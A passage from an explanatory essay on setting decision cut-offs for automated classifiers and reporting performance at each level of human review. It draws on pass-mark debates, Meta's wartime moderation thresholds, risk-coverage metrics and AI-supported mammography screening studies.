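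Finally, the company has to estimate how risky each band is. Suppose it didn't know that 1% of band B is bad and checked 100 random cases. About 8% of the time, it would find three or more bad ones, estimate a rate above the lower cut-off of 0.02, and conclude that it should review all 2,000 cases a day. Two equally careful teams could reach opposite conclusions because they drew different samples. Checking 1,000 cases would reduce the chance of this mistake to below 1 in 500, but more data would not settle a dispute about the price of distress or the size of a budget.

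### The dispute over pass marks

Specialists in educational testing argued about the same problem in the 1970s, when US states such as Oregon were trying to set minimum standards for high-school graduation. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) examined six ways of choosing a pass mark and found every attempt "blatantly arbitrary" or dependent on arbitrary premises. A journal published the argument with several replies in 1978.

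Some methods of setting pass marks were little more than habit. Experts would start from 100%, subtract something for carelessness, and stop at 95%, 85% or 80%. This also ignored how hard the questions were. In one reading test, two questions measured the same narrow skill, recognising a vowel followed by "r", but 88% of second-grade pupils could pick out "girl" and only 56% could pick out "firm". A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore be much easier to reach on questions like "girl" than on questions like "firm".

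In more careful methods, judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would do. Glass doubted that such a candidate could be defined, and compared the idea with the "minimal lethal dose" that toxicologists had abandoned decades earlier. No dose of a poison kills nearly every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. Glass argued that any minimum typing speed for a secretary would likewise have exceptions.

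The strongest evidence came from an experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges used two established methods to set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional examination. Ebel's method, in which judges rate the relevance and difficulty of each question, gave a pass mark of 69%. Nedelsky's method, in which judges cross out the answers a borderline candidate could rule out and assume the candidate guesses among the rest, gave 46%. Assuming a typical spread of results, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower.

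Popham and Block replied in 1978 that a pass mark can rest on judgement without being capricious. A licensing board, for example, has to protect the public from incompetent practitioners, so it has a reason to set some minimum even if it can't prove that 70% is better than 71%. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods*, a training text, describes how specialists gradually stopped treating the pass mark as a quantity to be estimated. It quotes Shepard's 1984 view that the standard is "a psychological construct in the judges' minds".

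A related reply is that pass marks are justified by their results. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn reads Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven as defending pass marks on the basis that they help improve education, although Dorn is unsure this summary is entirely fair. This justification requires someone to check the results, and ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* advises testing whether a pass mark serves its purpose and changing it if experience shows it doesn't.

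Popham was right that judgement and caprice are different things, but even with eight careful judges, the share of candidates who passed in the experiment could have differed ninefold. Arbitrariness is therefore a matter of degree. A pass mark that could reasonably have been one point higher or lower is much less troubling than one that could have been 23 points lower.

Glass similarly concluded that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman" but that less of it is safer. In 1975, a Florida school district replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with a combination of several cut-offs. The old definition had covered about 10% of pupils. Far fewer met the new one, so in September many pupils who no longer qualified arrived in ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district restored the old rule. Glass thought it should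 have aimed for a smaller reduction, to 8% or 7%. A payments company can guard against similar disruption by counting how many cases a new cut-off would affect before introducing it.

Glass preferred to use test results without pass marks where possible. A school can simply report a pupil's score, but a payments company has to approve or refuse each payment. The civil service examinations Glass describes are a closer parallel. They had no pass mark. Officials ranked the candidates and worked down the list until they had filled the vacancies, so the number of vacancies determined who got a job, much as the number of analysts determines which payments get a review.

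### When the costs and capacity are fixed

A manager might object that the debate over pass marks doesn't apply to a company that calculates its cut-offs. Once the company has set its costs, its review capacity and the probability for each case, the best plan follows by arithmetic, so only those inputs can be arbitrary.

This is largely correct, and Glass accepted the arithmetic when discussing the same approach to pass marks. But Glass thought the calculation only postpones the arbitrary step, because it needs one figure for how bad it is to fail a student who would have succeeded and another for how bad it is to pass one who will drop out, and different people would supply different figures.

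Postponing it is still useful, because the calculation can show that a cut-off is wrong without showing that any single one is right. The company's early cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.90 approve all of band C, even though they leave analysts with spare time. That makes sense only if a false approval costs $200 or less. Managers who disagree about whether the cost is $500 or $3,000 can therefore agree to reject those cut-offs, which they could not have done by debating whether 0.20 sounds strict enough.

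The objection does leave out two choices. The arithmetic assigns the last 150 reviews to band C, but someone still has to choose which 150 of the 600 payments get them. Someone also has to choose the goal. A company that minimises cost and a company that automates as much as a 1% error limit allows will choose different cut-offs from the same data.

### How Meta changed its cut-offs

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the scores at which its software automatically removed posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, discussed the change in two rulings that December. A Board summary lists four affected policies, on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. Meta was facing a surge of violent posts and chose to miss fewer of them, accepting more wrongful removals. A post could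 get the same risk score as before but now be removed automatically.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* ruling concerns a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video from Instagram and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it found too little human oversight and thought that the lower cut-off might have made matters worse. However, the classifier rejected the appeal with "a high confidence level" and might have removed the video under the old cut-off too, so the case is better evidence against letting software decide appeals than against lowering the cut-off.

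In the other ruling, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, reviewer capacity directly affected whose posts were allowed. Meta had banned videos showing hostages being captured, but families began sharing them to call for the hostages' release. Around 20 October, Meta made an exception only for accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers to include everyone. It extended the exception to all users on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. The Board found a gradual introduction reasonable in principle but this one too slow. It also wrote that Meta's frequent changes and lack of openness could give its approach an "outward appearance of arbitrariness".

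Meta had described the lower removal cut-offs as temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by 11 December 2023. That month, according to PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, the company said it would give no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations. Two later progress reports on human rights in Israel and Palestine (Meta, 2024; Meta, 2025) do not mention the cut-offs, though they mainly cover an earlier review of events in 2021. In the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, Meta says it has reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but it does not give a date or mention the cut-offs.

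Outsiders still have little information for judging such decisions. In an October 2026 statement about elections, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta publishes broad counts of its activity but no measures of how well its enforcement works.

### Separate cut-offs for different groups

Meta also changed the cut-off for hiding comments, this time by different amounts in different places. In a December 2023 letter, US senator Elizabeth Warren cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its software was 80% certain of a violation. After the attacks, Meta lowered the cut-off to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

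If the scores are calibrated and the only choice is to hide a comment or leave it up, each cut-off implies a judgement about how bad one mistake is compared with the other. An 80% cut-off implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as leaving up one that breaks the rules. A 40% cut-off implies that leaving up a comment that breaks the rules is one and a half times as bad as wrongly hiding one, and a 25% cut-off implies that it is three times as bad. Meta may not have reasoned this way, but anyone defending the 25% cut-off would need to explain why the balance of harms was different for Palestinians.

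Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports Meta's explanation that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That alone doesn't justify a lower cut-off. A calibrated score already accounts for how often violations occur, so a comment scored 0.30 has a 30% chance of breaking the rules wherever it comes from. The argument works only if the classifier was underestimating the risk of Palestinian comments. For example, if the odds of a violation were twice what the classifier assumed, a score of 0.25 would mean a true probability of 0.40, and the lower cut-off would merely restore equal treatment.

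Some evidence suggested errors in the opposite direction. The *Al-Shifa Hospital* ruling cites a Meta-commissioned review that found unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. The BBC saw internal messages in which an engineer worried that a change to the moderation of Palestinians' comments could introduce a new bias. If a classifier mistakes harmless Arabic phrases for threats, it scores those comments too high, and the cut-off for them would need to be higher to compensate.

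The invented company could face the same question if its band C payments, all scored 0.10, came equally from two countries with fraud rates of 6% and 14%. Reviewing 150 of these payments at random would catch 15 frauds a day. Reviewing 150 from the second country alone would catch 21, saving another $6,000 a day. The company would get the same result by correcting the scores to 0.06 and 0.14 and applying one cut-off to both countries. A single cut-off on uncorrected scores is therefore not neutral, because it treats different risks as equal.

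The case against separate cut-offs is that 129 of those 150 reviews would fall on honest customers from one country, while honest customers from the other would never be checked. If analysts look for fraud mainly in one group, they will also find most of it there, and their records will seem to justify looking there again. Separate cut-offs also need separate samples, so each estimate is based on fewer cases. When the groups are nationalities, the company should first look for features of the payments themselves that explain the difference, such as a mismatched delivery address. The Oversight Board holds that restrictions on expression must not discriminate by nationality or ethnicity, and anti-discrimination law may forbid such distinctions in other fields.

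Even when scores are calibrated for both countries, treating their honest customers equally can conflict with keeping costs down. Suppose that each country has about the same number of honest customers, but 80 of the 100 payments in band E come from one of them. Blocking the band turns away 12 honest customers from that country and three from the other. To equalise the numbers, the company could approve 60 of the 80 payments, which would spare nine honest customers but let through 51 frauds, at a net cost of $46,500 a day. If its analysts made no mistakes, it could instead equalise them by moving 60 reviews from band C to band E, at a cost of only $1,500. An organisation that wants equal treatment will often find it cheaper to change who gets reviewed than who gets blocked.

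Separate cut-offs are easiest to defend when they correct an error in the scores, measured on labelled cases from each group, and hardest to defend when they rest on a general impression that one group breaks the rules more often.

### Reasons, lotteries and appeals

An organisation can write down why it chose a cut-off, including the costs it assumed, the number of reviewers, the person responsible and the date of the next check. This makes choices made on a whim harder to hide, and it prevents a temporary cut-off from becoming permanent simply because everyone forgot about it. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to announce how long exceptions to its rules will last and when they expire. But written reasons don't make the chosen number the only reasonable one, and someone can invent them afterwards.

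Publishing the exact number is riskier, because a fraudster who knows the cut-off can aim just below it. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reports that Meta announced it was lowering the threshold for keeping posts out of recommendations, but gives no figure. A payments company could publish its reasons and give the figures only to an auditor.

A table of alternatives, like the one above for the cost of a false approval, shows which disagreements matter, but someone has to choose its range. If that table had stopped at $2,000, it would have left out the jump to 2,950 reviews. Reporting performance at many cut-offs also shows the alternatives, but the company still has to pick a cut-off.

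For equal cases, a lottery is fairer than most other methods. If the company draws its 150 band C reviews at random, each payment has a one in four chance of being reviewed. If analysts take the first 150 of the day instead, fraudsters will learn to wait until the afternoon. But the company should use a lottery only after it has used the information it has. A $5,000 payment puts more money at risk than a $50 payment with the same score.

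People may also dislike being subject to a lottery. Samaha quotes an American judge who wrote in 1811 that every honest man must condemn deciding a contested case by lot, and notes that judges have more recently punished colleagues for flipping coins. The objection seems weaker when a company uses a lottery to choose who gets an analyst's attention than when a court uses one to choose who wins a case. It would be much stronger if the company drew lots to decide whom to block.

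Milder actions near the cut-off reduce the harm of falling on the wrong side. During the Gaza war, Meta withheld the "strikes" that can lead to an account's suspension when software removed copies of videos Meta had already banned. Meta's Oversight Board thought such measures helpful but insufficient, because people still could not share the posts. A payments company could ask a customer to confirm a suspicious payment by phone instead of refusing it.

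Appeals help most when they bring in new information. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people should learn why a post came down and whether software made the decision, and should be able to explain context such as satire. Sending an appeal back to the same classifier achieves little because it will probably repeat its mistake. The Al-Shifa appeal ended that way, and in another ruling the Oversight Board describes three appeals against posts Meta had left up, all of which Meta closed after an automated assessment. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Board also has "due process concerns" about account bans.

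Appeals also use up review capacity. The company automatically blocks 150 payments a day, 16 of them from honest customers. If only those 16 appealed, reviewing their cases would recover $8,000 and displace band C reviews worth $1,600. If all 150 appealed, including the fraudsters, the displaced reviews would be worth $15,000. Assuming every honest customer appeals, the process recovers more than it displaces only if fewer than 80 people a day use it. Above that number, the company would have to hire more analysts or accept the loss so that everyone gets a hearing.

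## Reporting performance at every level of human review

With 400 reviews a day, the invented company's errors cost it $80,000. That figure depends on the number of analysts as well as the classifier, so it is little use to a manager who wants to hire more analysts or a smaller firm considering the same software. Both need to know what errors would cost at other levels of review, which the company can plot as a single curve.

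### Building the curve

The company ranks its cases by the loss that a review would avoid, as it did to allocate its 400 reviews. It starts with the software deciding every case, then moves cases from the top of the ranking to the analysts, a few at a time, until the analysts review all 10,000. At each step, it records the whole system's errors. If the analysts make no mistakes, the results are as follows.

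| Reviews a day | Review rate | Last cases added | Daily loss from errors | Loss plus cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| 250 | 2.5% | Band D | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 400 | 4% | A quarter of band C | $80,000 | $88,000 |
| 850 | 8.5% | The rest of band C | $35,000 | $52,000 |
| 950 | 9.5% | Band E | $27,500 | $46,500 |
| 3,000 | 30% | Bands B and F | $7,000 | $67,000 |
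| 10,000 | 100% | Band A | $0 | $200,000 |

The first 250 reviews remove 44% of the loss from errors, and the last 7,000 remove 4%. The combined cost of errors and reviews is lowest at 950 reviews a day, the same number that the cost-based cut-offs gave. Reviewing every output would cost more than having no analysts.

The curve can turn upward if analysts make mistakes. If they catch 80% of fraud and wrongly stop 5% of good cases, as assumed earlier, the loss from errors is lowest at 850 reviews, at $84,250. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would raise it to about $306,000, because the analysts would stop hundreds of honest customers whom the software would have approved.

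### Error rates at each level of coverage

Research papers usually plot an error rate, instead of a loss, against coverage, which gives the risk-coverage curve. *From Accuracy to Trust* (Tayebjee, 2026), a talk from France's statistical office, recommends this curve for coding survey answers. A model that codes 94.8% of job descriptions correctly makes 5,200 errors in 100,000 records if nobody checks them. A confidence cut-off can catch more of those errors if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this. Tayebjee therefore advises statistical offices to decide on the highest error rate they will accept, then compare how many records each model can code automatically at that rate.

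The vertical axis can show either the selective risk, which is the error rate among automatically decided cases, or the generalised risk, which is the error rate among all cases. The company's figures for the two are close at the review rates it can afford, but the gap widens as people decide more cases.

| Reviews a day | Coverage | Automatic errors | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
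| 0 | 100% | 253 | 2.53% | 2.53% |
| 400 | 96% | 88 | 0.92% | 0.88% |
| 950 | 90.5% | 28 | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 7 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Selective risk and generalised risk can differ widely at very low coverage. If the software decides only the 100 cases it is surest of, out of 10,000, and gets one wrong, the selective risk is 1% but the generalised risk is 0.01%. A single confident error can therefore cause a spike in the selective curve, while the generalised curve starts at zero and never falls as coverage grows.

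Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, recommend the selective risk for a patient whose scan the software has already judged, because it gives the chance that such a judgement is wrong. They recommend the generalised risk for comparing whole systems, because it counts every error that a system lets through, across all patients.

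### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare many classifiers want a single number for each, most commonly the area under the selective curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight of each error in this average. The weight is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of all cases with lower confidence than the error. An error with median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much.

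Confident errors are dangerous, so some extra weight is reasonable, but Traub and colleagues argue that this is far too much. They propose the area under the generalised curve (AUGRC), in which an error's weight is simply *G*. The confident error then counts about twice as much as the middling one. When every error counts equally, the area is

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,q\,(1-q)+\tfrac12(1-q)^2,$$

where *q* is the classifier's accuracy without any review, and *A* is its failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. For an accuracy of 0.9 and a failure AUROC of 0.8, the AUGRC is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.023. Averaged over all review rates from 0 to 100%, 2.3% of all cases are errors that nobody catches. With the same accuracy, ranking the cases at random would give 0.05 and ranking them perfectly would give 0.005.

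The formula guarantees that a classifier with better accuracy and better ranking gets a better AUGRC, but such a classifier can still get a worse AURC. On a standard collection of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found a method that beat another on both accuracy and ranking but had a worse AURC. This was because a handful of its 446 errors came high in the confidence ranking. Those photographs were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the worse AURC partly reflected mistakes in the data.

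The researchers then ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. The rankings were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. Both areas are inexact when the test set is small. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimates of AURC are biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

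### When two curves cross

The system with the better area can also be the wrong one for a particular team. Suppose a vendor offers the company a second calibrated classifier for the same 10,000 cases. It gives 9,000 of them a score close to zero (3 are bad), 900 a score of 0.25 (225 are bad) and 100 a score of 0.93 (93 are bad). The table compares the daily loss from errors if analysts make no mistakes.

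| Reviews a day | Current classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $170,000 | $231,500 |
| 250 | $95,000 | $169,000 |
| 400 | $80,000 | $131,500 |
| 850 | $35,000 | $19,000 |
| 950 | $27,500 | $4,750 |
| 3,000 | $7,000 | $2,300 |
| Average over all review rates | $13,500 | $12,100 |

The last row is a version of AUGRC that counts errors in dollars, and the new classifier scores better on it. But the curves cross at about 743 reviews a day, and the new classifier is cheaper only above that point. The company's analysts can review only 400 cases a day, and at that level the new classifier would cost the company $51,500 more.

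Traub and colleagues suggest calculating only part of the area when some levels of coverage are irrelevant. Between 0 and 400 reviews, the average loss is $115,600 with the current classifier and $181,500 with the new one, so comparing partial areas leads this team to the right choice, the current classifier.

Unlike the partial area, the full curves also show that the new classifier would lower the total cost, including reviews, to $23,000 with 1,000 reviews a day. The current classifier's lowest total cost at any staffing level is $46,500. The company should therefore switch to the new classifier if it can hire more reviewers, and otherwise keep the current one. The RAND model of image analysts led to a similar conclusion, that the better of two classifiers can depend on the size of the team.

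Results reported at only one review rate are hard to compare for the same reason. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested rules for choosing which pixels of an eye photograph a person should check after software has traced the blood vessels. One rule sent 12% of pixels to a person and cut the error rate among the rest by 55%. Another sent 25% and cut it by about 80%. A clinic with time to check only 12% of pixels can't tell from the second rule's result at 25% how well that rule would perform at 12%.

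### Curves calculated without true labels

An organisation with two cut-offs can reach the same review rate in many ways, for example by lowering both together. Muric and Minton tried 900 pairs of cut-offs on 10,000 simulated cases, repeated each test 100 times, and plotted F1 against the share of cases reviewed. Their curve follows the pair with the highest F1 at each review rate. When scores were evenly split between high and low, the best F1 at a 20% review rate was about 0.93. Precision rose quickly with the first reviews and then levelled off, while recall improved more slowly.

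They also applied the method to a real system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed, and close to 0.99 with fewer than 5%. These results differ from the simulation partly because the simulated classifier's scores were much less confident. Its low scores averaged 0.12, so even a typical "clear" case had about a 12% chance of belonging to the other class.

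But Muric and Minton had no true labels for the real pairs, so they simulated labels from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. The resulting curve shows the F1 that the system would achieve if that assumption held, and an overconfident classifier would also get an excellent curve this way. Most of the real scores were at the low end of the scale. In the simulations, scores with that distribution needed the most review, yet the real system did better than any simulated one. The researchers attribute this to its extreme confidence about most pairs, which makes it more important that they couldn't check that confidence against true labels.

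The invented company's curve has the same weakness, because it adds up scores. If 3% of band B were bad instead of 1%, the curve would still show a loss of $80,000 at 400 reviews, but the true loss would be $120,000. Muric and Minton also assume perfect reviewers, which can only make the curve look better. They use the real example to show that the method runs on real scores, and they advise checking calibration before choosing cut-offs. Once a company has labelled cases, it should count actual errors at each review rate instead of adding up scores.

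### Missed cancers at every cut-off

Breast screening provides some of the best tests against real outcomes, because hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer. Doctors use "recall" to mean asking a woman back for more tests, so the rest of this discussion uses "call-back" for that and "sensitivity" for the share of cancers found. Specificity is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

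Bernstein and colleagues reported results for every rule-out cut-off from 0.01 to 0.85 on 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. The table gives five of these cut-offs. Its last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many readings each step saves for every additional cancer that radiologists had caught but the rule-out would miss.

| Cut-off | Images no one reads | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists in practice | Readings saved per additional caught cancer lost |
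|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 5,600 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 1,070 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 510 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 320 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 475 | 344 | 110 |

A common statistical rule is to choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.20. Under this rule, a percentage point of sensitivity counts the same as a percentage point of specificity. With the table, a hospital can decide whether avoiding 320 readings justifies missing one cancer.

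The choice between selective and generalised risk matters here too. When the cut-off rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the cancer rate among the unread images rises from 0.12% to 0.26%, so the risk seems to double. But the number of cancers among them more than quadruples, from 49 to 223, because the number of unread images also doubles.

Radiologists with fewer images to read might find some of the cancers they now miss. Bernstein and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists found 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of those cancers. At 30%, a hospital could stop reading 36% of images without missing more cancers overall. At 70%, it could stop reading 53%. These four detection rates are assumptions, and the safe level of automation depends heavily on the true rate, so a hospital would have to measure that rate among its own radiologists before relying on any of these results.

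### Pairs of cut-offs in German screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested software that scores mammograms and applies two cut-offs. The software classifies a mammogram as normal if it scores below the lower cut-off, and a "safety net" classifies it as suspicious if it scores above the upper one. A radiologist decides the rest. The researchers tried 16 pairs of cut-offs, setting the lower one so that a chosen share of cancers scored above it and the upper one so that a chosen share of normal images scored below it.

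The table shows results from two screening sites whose images were not used to build the software. The names of the settings give the two shares.

| Setting (cancers above lower cut-off / normal images below upper) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly classified as normal without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no software | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
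| 95% / 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% / 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 98% / 98% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| 99% / 99% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| 99% / 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software alone did worse than a radiologist, but several combinations of the two beat the radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity. The table also gives reason to rule out the 99%/99% setting, which has slightly lower sensitivity and specificity than 97%/98% and saves much less work. The differences in accuracy between these two settings could be due to chance, but the difference in workload is too large for that.

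The last two rows save the same amount of work and differ only in the upper cut-off. Moving from the first to the second raises sensitivity by 3.7 points and lowers specificity by 3. If about 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, this means flagging roughly 130 more healthy women for each additional cancer found. A curve with one error measure can't show this trade-off, so an organisation that hasn't decided how to weigh the two kinds of error should plot them separately.

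The study has two important limits. It counts only cancers that screening had found, so it leaves out cancers that both human readers missed. It also assumes that the radiologist accepts every confident classification by the software. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

A later study of Vara's software in everyday use, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, supports the main finding. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women either way. The safety net led to 204 of the cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups, and the evidence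 is weaker than a randomised trial would give.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and call-backs would have been 15% lower. This gives a second point on the curve, although it was calculated rather than observed.

### Seventeen ways to use one system

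Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence, but usually for only one or two levels of human review. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial MASAI, in which AI support raised cancer detection by 29% and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. A hospital that wanted to cut reading by 20% or 60% would learn little from those figures about what to expect.

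de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using one AI system among 10,889 women in Aberdeen, a study known as GEMINI. The vendor supplied a set of fixed cut-offs, and the researchers used four of them. Operating point 1 raises the fewest false alarms, and operating point 4 finds the most cancers. Two radiologists or other trained readers judged every mammogram as usual, without seeing the software's opinion.

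The researchers studied three uses of the software and their combinations:

- as an additional reader, it flags women whom the human readers didn't call back, and senior readers look at those images again;
- in "triage", it replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first;
- in "triage negatives", it replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that the woman needs no further tests.

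The table compares some of the results with ordinary double reading. Workload means the number of times a person reads an examination, assuming one person takes each second look.

| Use of the software (operating point) | Cancers detected | Women called back | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional reader (2) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Additional reader (1) | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage (1) | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
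| Triage negatives (3) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage negatives (3) with additional reader (2) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Three other combinations of triage negatives and additional reader | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

No row in the table is best on every measure. A programme short of staff might choose triage, one with too many false alarms might choose triage negatives, and one that wants to find more cancers might choose a combination. The researchers chose the first combination listed as their main one before collecting data, so they couldn't pick the best-looking one afterwards.

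The combinations differ very little in how many cancers they detect. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers, and the additional reader at operating point 2 led to 11 more. An increase of 8.5% is 9 cancers, so the best and worst combinations in the table differ by only two cancers. The differences in workload are based on thousands of readings, so they are much more reliable.

The software was used live only as an additional reader at operating point 2. It flagged 1,345 women, and the senior readers called back 55 of them. De Vries and colleagues simulated the other uses from the recorded opinions of people and software. The simulations assume people would read the same way if the software replaced a colleague.

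The software also couldn't process about 10% of the examinations it received. Those women still need two human readers, so the 31% saving among women in the study would be about 28% across everyone whose images it received. Reports of coverage should count such cases as human work.

### Measuring review in hours

The number of readings can be a poor measure of the work involved. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated using Google's system as the second reader on records from five British screening services. The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%. But the system's readings differed from the first reader's more often than a second person's did, so the number of readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. Those readings take longer, so total reading time fell by only 32%.

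Work that comes after the review can use up the rest of the saving. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that breast radiologists in Norway spend 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time, or 3.3 full-time years of work nationally. Each woman called back takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the call-back rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take 4.6 years of work, more than the 3.3 saved.

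A curve plotted against the share of images read would show a 50% reduction in work in that situation, even though radiologists would be busier than before. A payments company should likewise count the hours its staff spend on reviews, complaints and appeals.

### How curves go out of date

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system at two London services without letting its results affect patients. They had set the cut-offs using records from around 2016, and they ran the live test from late 2023 to early 2024. In the first two weeks or so, the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the cut-offs, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

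The system ranked mammograms as well in the live test as on the old records, but the old cut-offs now corresponded to a different point on the curve. Newer X-ray machines were one likely reason. In the old records, the system's call-back rate was 10.9% for images from a newer model of machine and 6.3% for images from its predecessor.

A software update can change the curve, so a hospital's old curve may not describe the new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system for reading mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found in screening, and the newer version to 93.5%.

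Results from elsewhere can't replace a curve measured locally, because performance varies widely between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined published studies and found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software working alone, but the predicted range for a new setting was 0.73 (mediocre) to 0.96 (excellent). Neither publication year nor study design explained the variation.

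### A minimum report

A useful report on a system that divides cases between software and people needs six things. The invented company's version would look like this.

1. The curve comes first, with the errors of the whole system at each review rate. The company should plot frauds approved and honest customers blocked separately, as well as the combined loss, and state whether it counted errors in labelled cases or added up scores.

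2. Error bars show how much the curve could change with a different sample. If the company had labels for one full day's cases and found 72 approved frauds at 400 reviews, the true average would probably lie between 56 and 91. At 3,000 reviews, with 7 approved frauds, it would lie between 3 and 14, which is a much wider range in proportion. The usual method, which both Bernstein and colleagues and Leibig and colleagues used, is to resample the labelled cases about 1,000 times and recalculate the results each time. To compare two classifiers, the company should use the same resampled cases for both and report the range of the difference between them.

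3. The current operating point should be marked on the curve, with the cut-offs, the version of the classifier and the date. The company's point is 400 reviews a day, with cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.80 and a random quarter of the cases scored exactly 0.10 going to analysts.

4. The feasible range is the part of the curve that the organisation could actually use. For the company, it ends at 400 reviews a day, or about 350 if customers need quick decisions. It also depends on which automatic actions the law allows. Without automatic blocking, errors at 400 reviews would cost $87,000 instead of $80,000, and the whole curve would be different.

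5. Reviewer accuracy should be a measured figure, with its own uncertainty. If the test with planted frauds puts the analysts' catch rate between 71% and 87%, and they wrongly stop 5% of good cases, errors at 400 reviews cost between $102,000 and $120,000 a day. Even the lower figure is well above the $80,000 on the curve for perfect analysts.

6. Results by group can reveal problems that the overall curve hides. In the earlier example of two countries with fraud rates of 6% and 14% in band C, random reviews would leave about 31 of the 45 approved frauds in that band coming from the second country. Small groups need particular care. In one ethnic group with 21 cancers, Kelly and colleagues found the software's sensitivity 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one woman. They estimate that measuring a group's sensitivity to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 cancers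 found in screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. For a group too small to supply that many, the company should publish the wide range it has and keep collecting labels.
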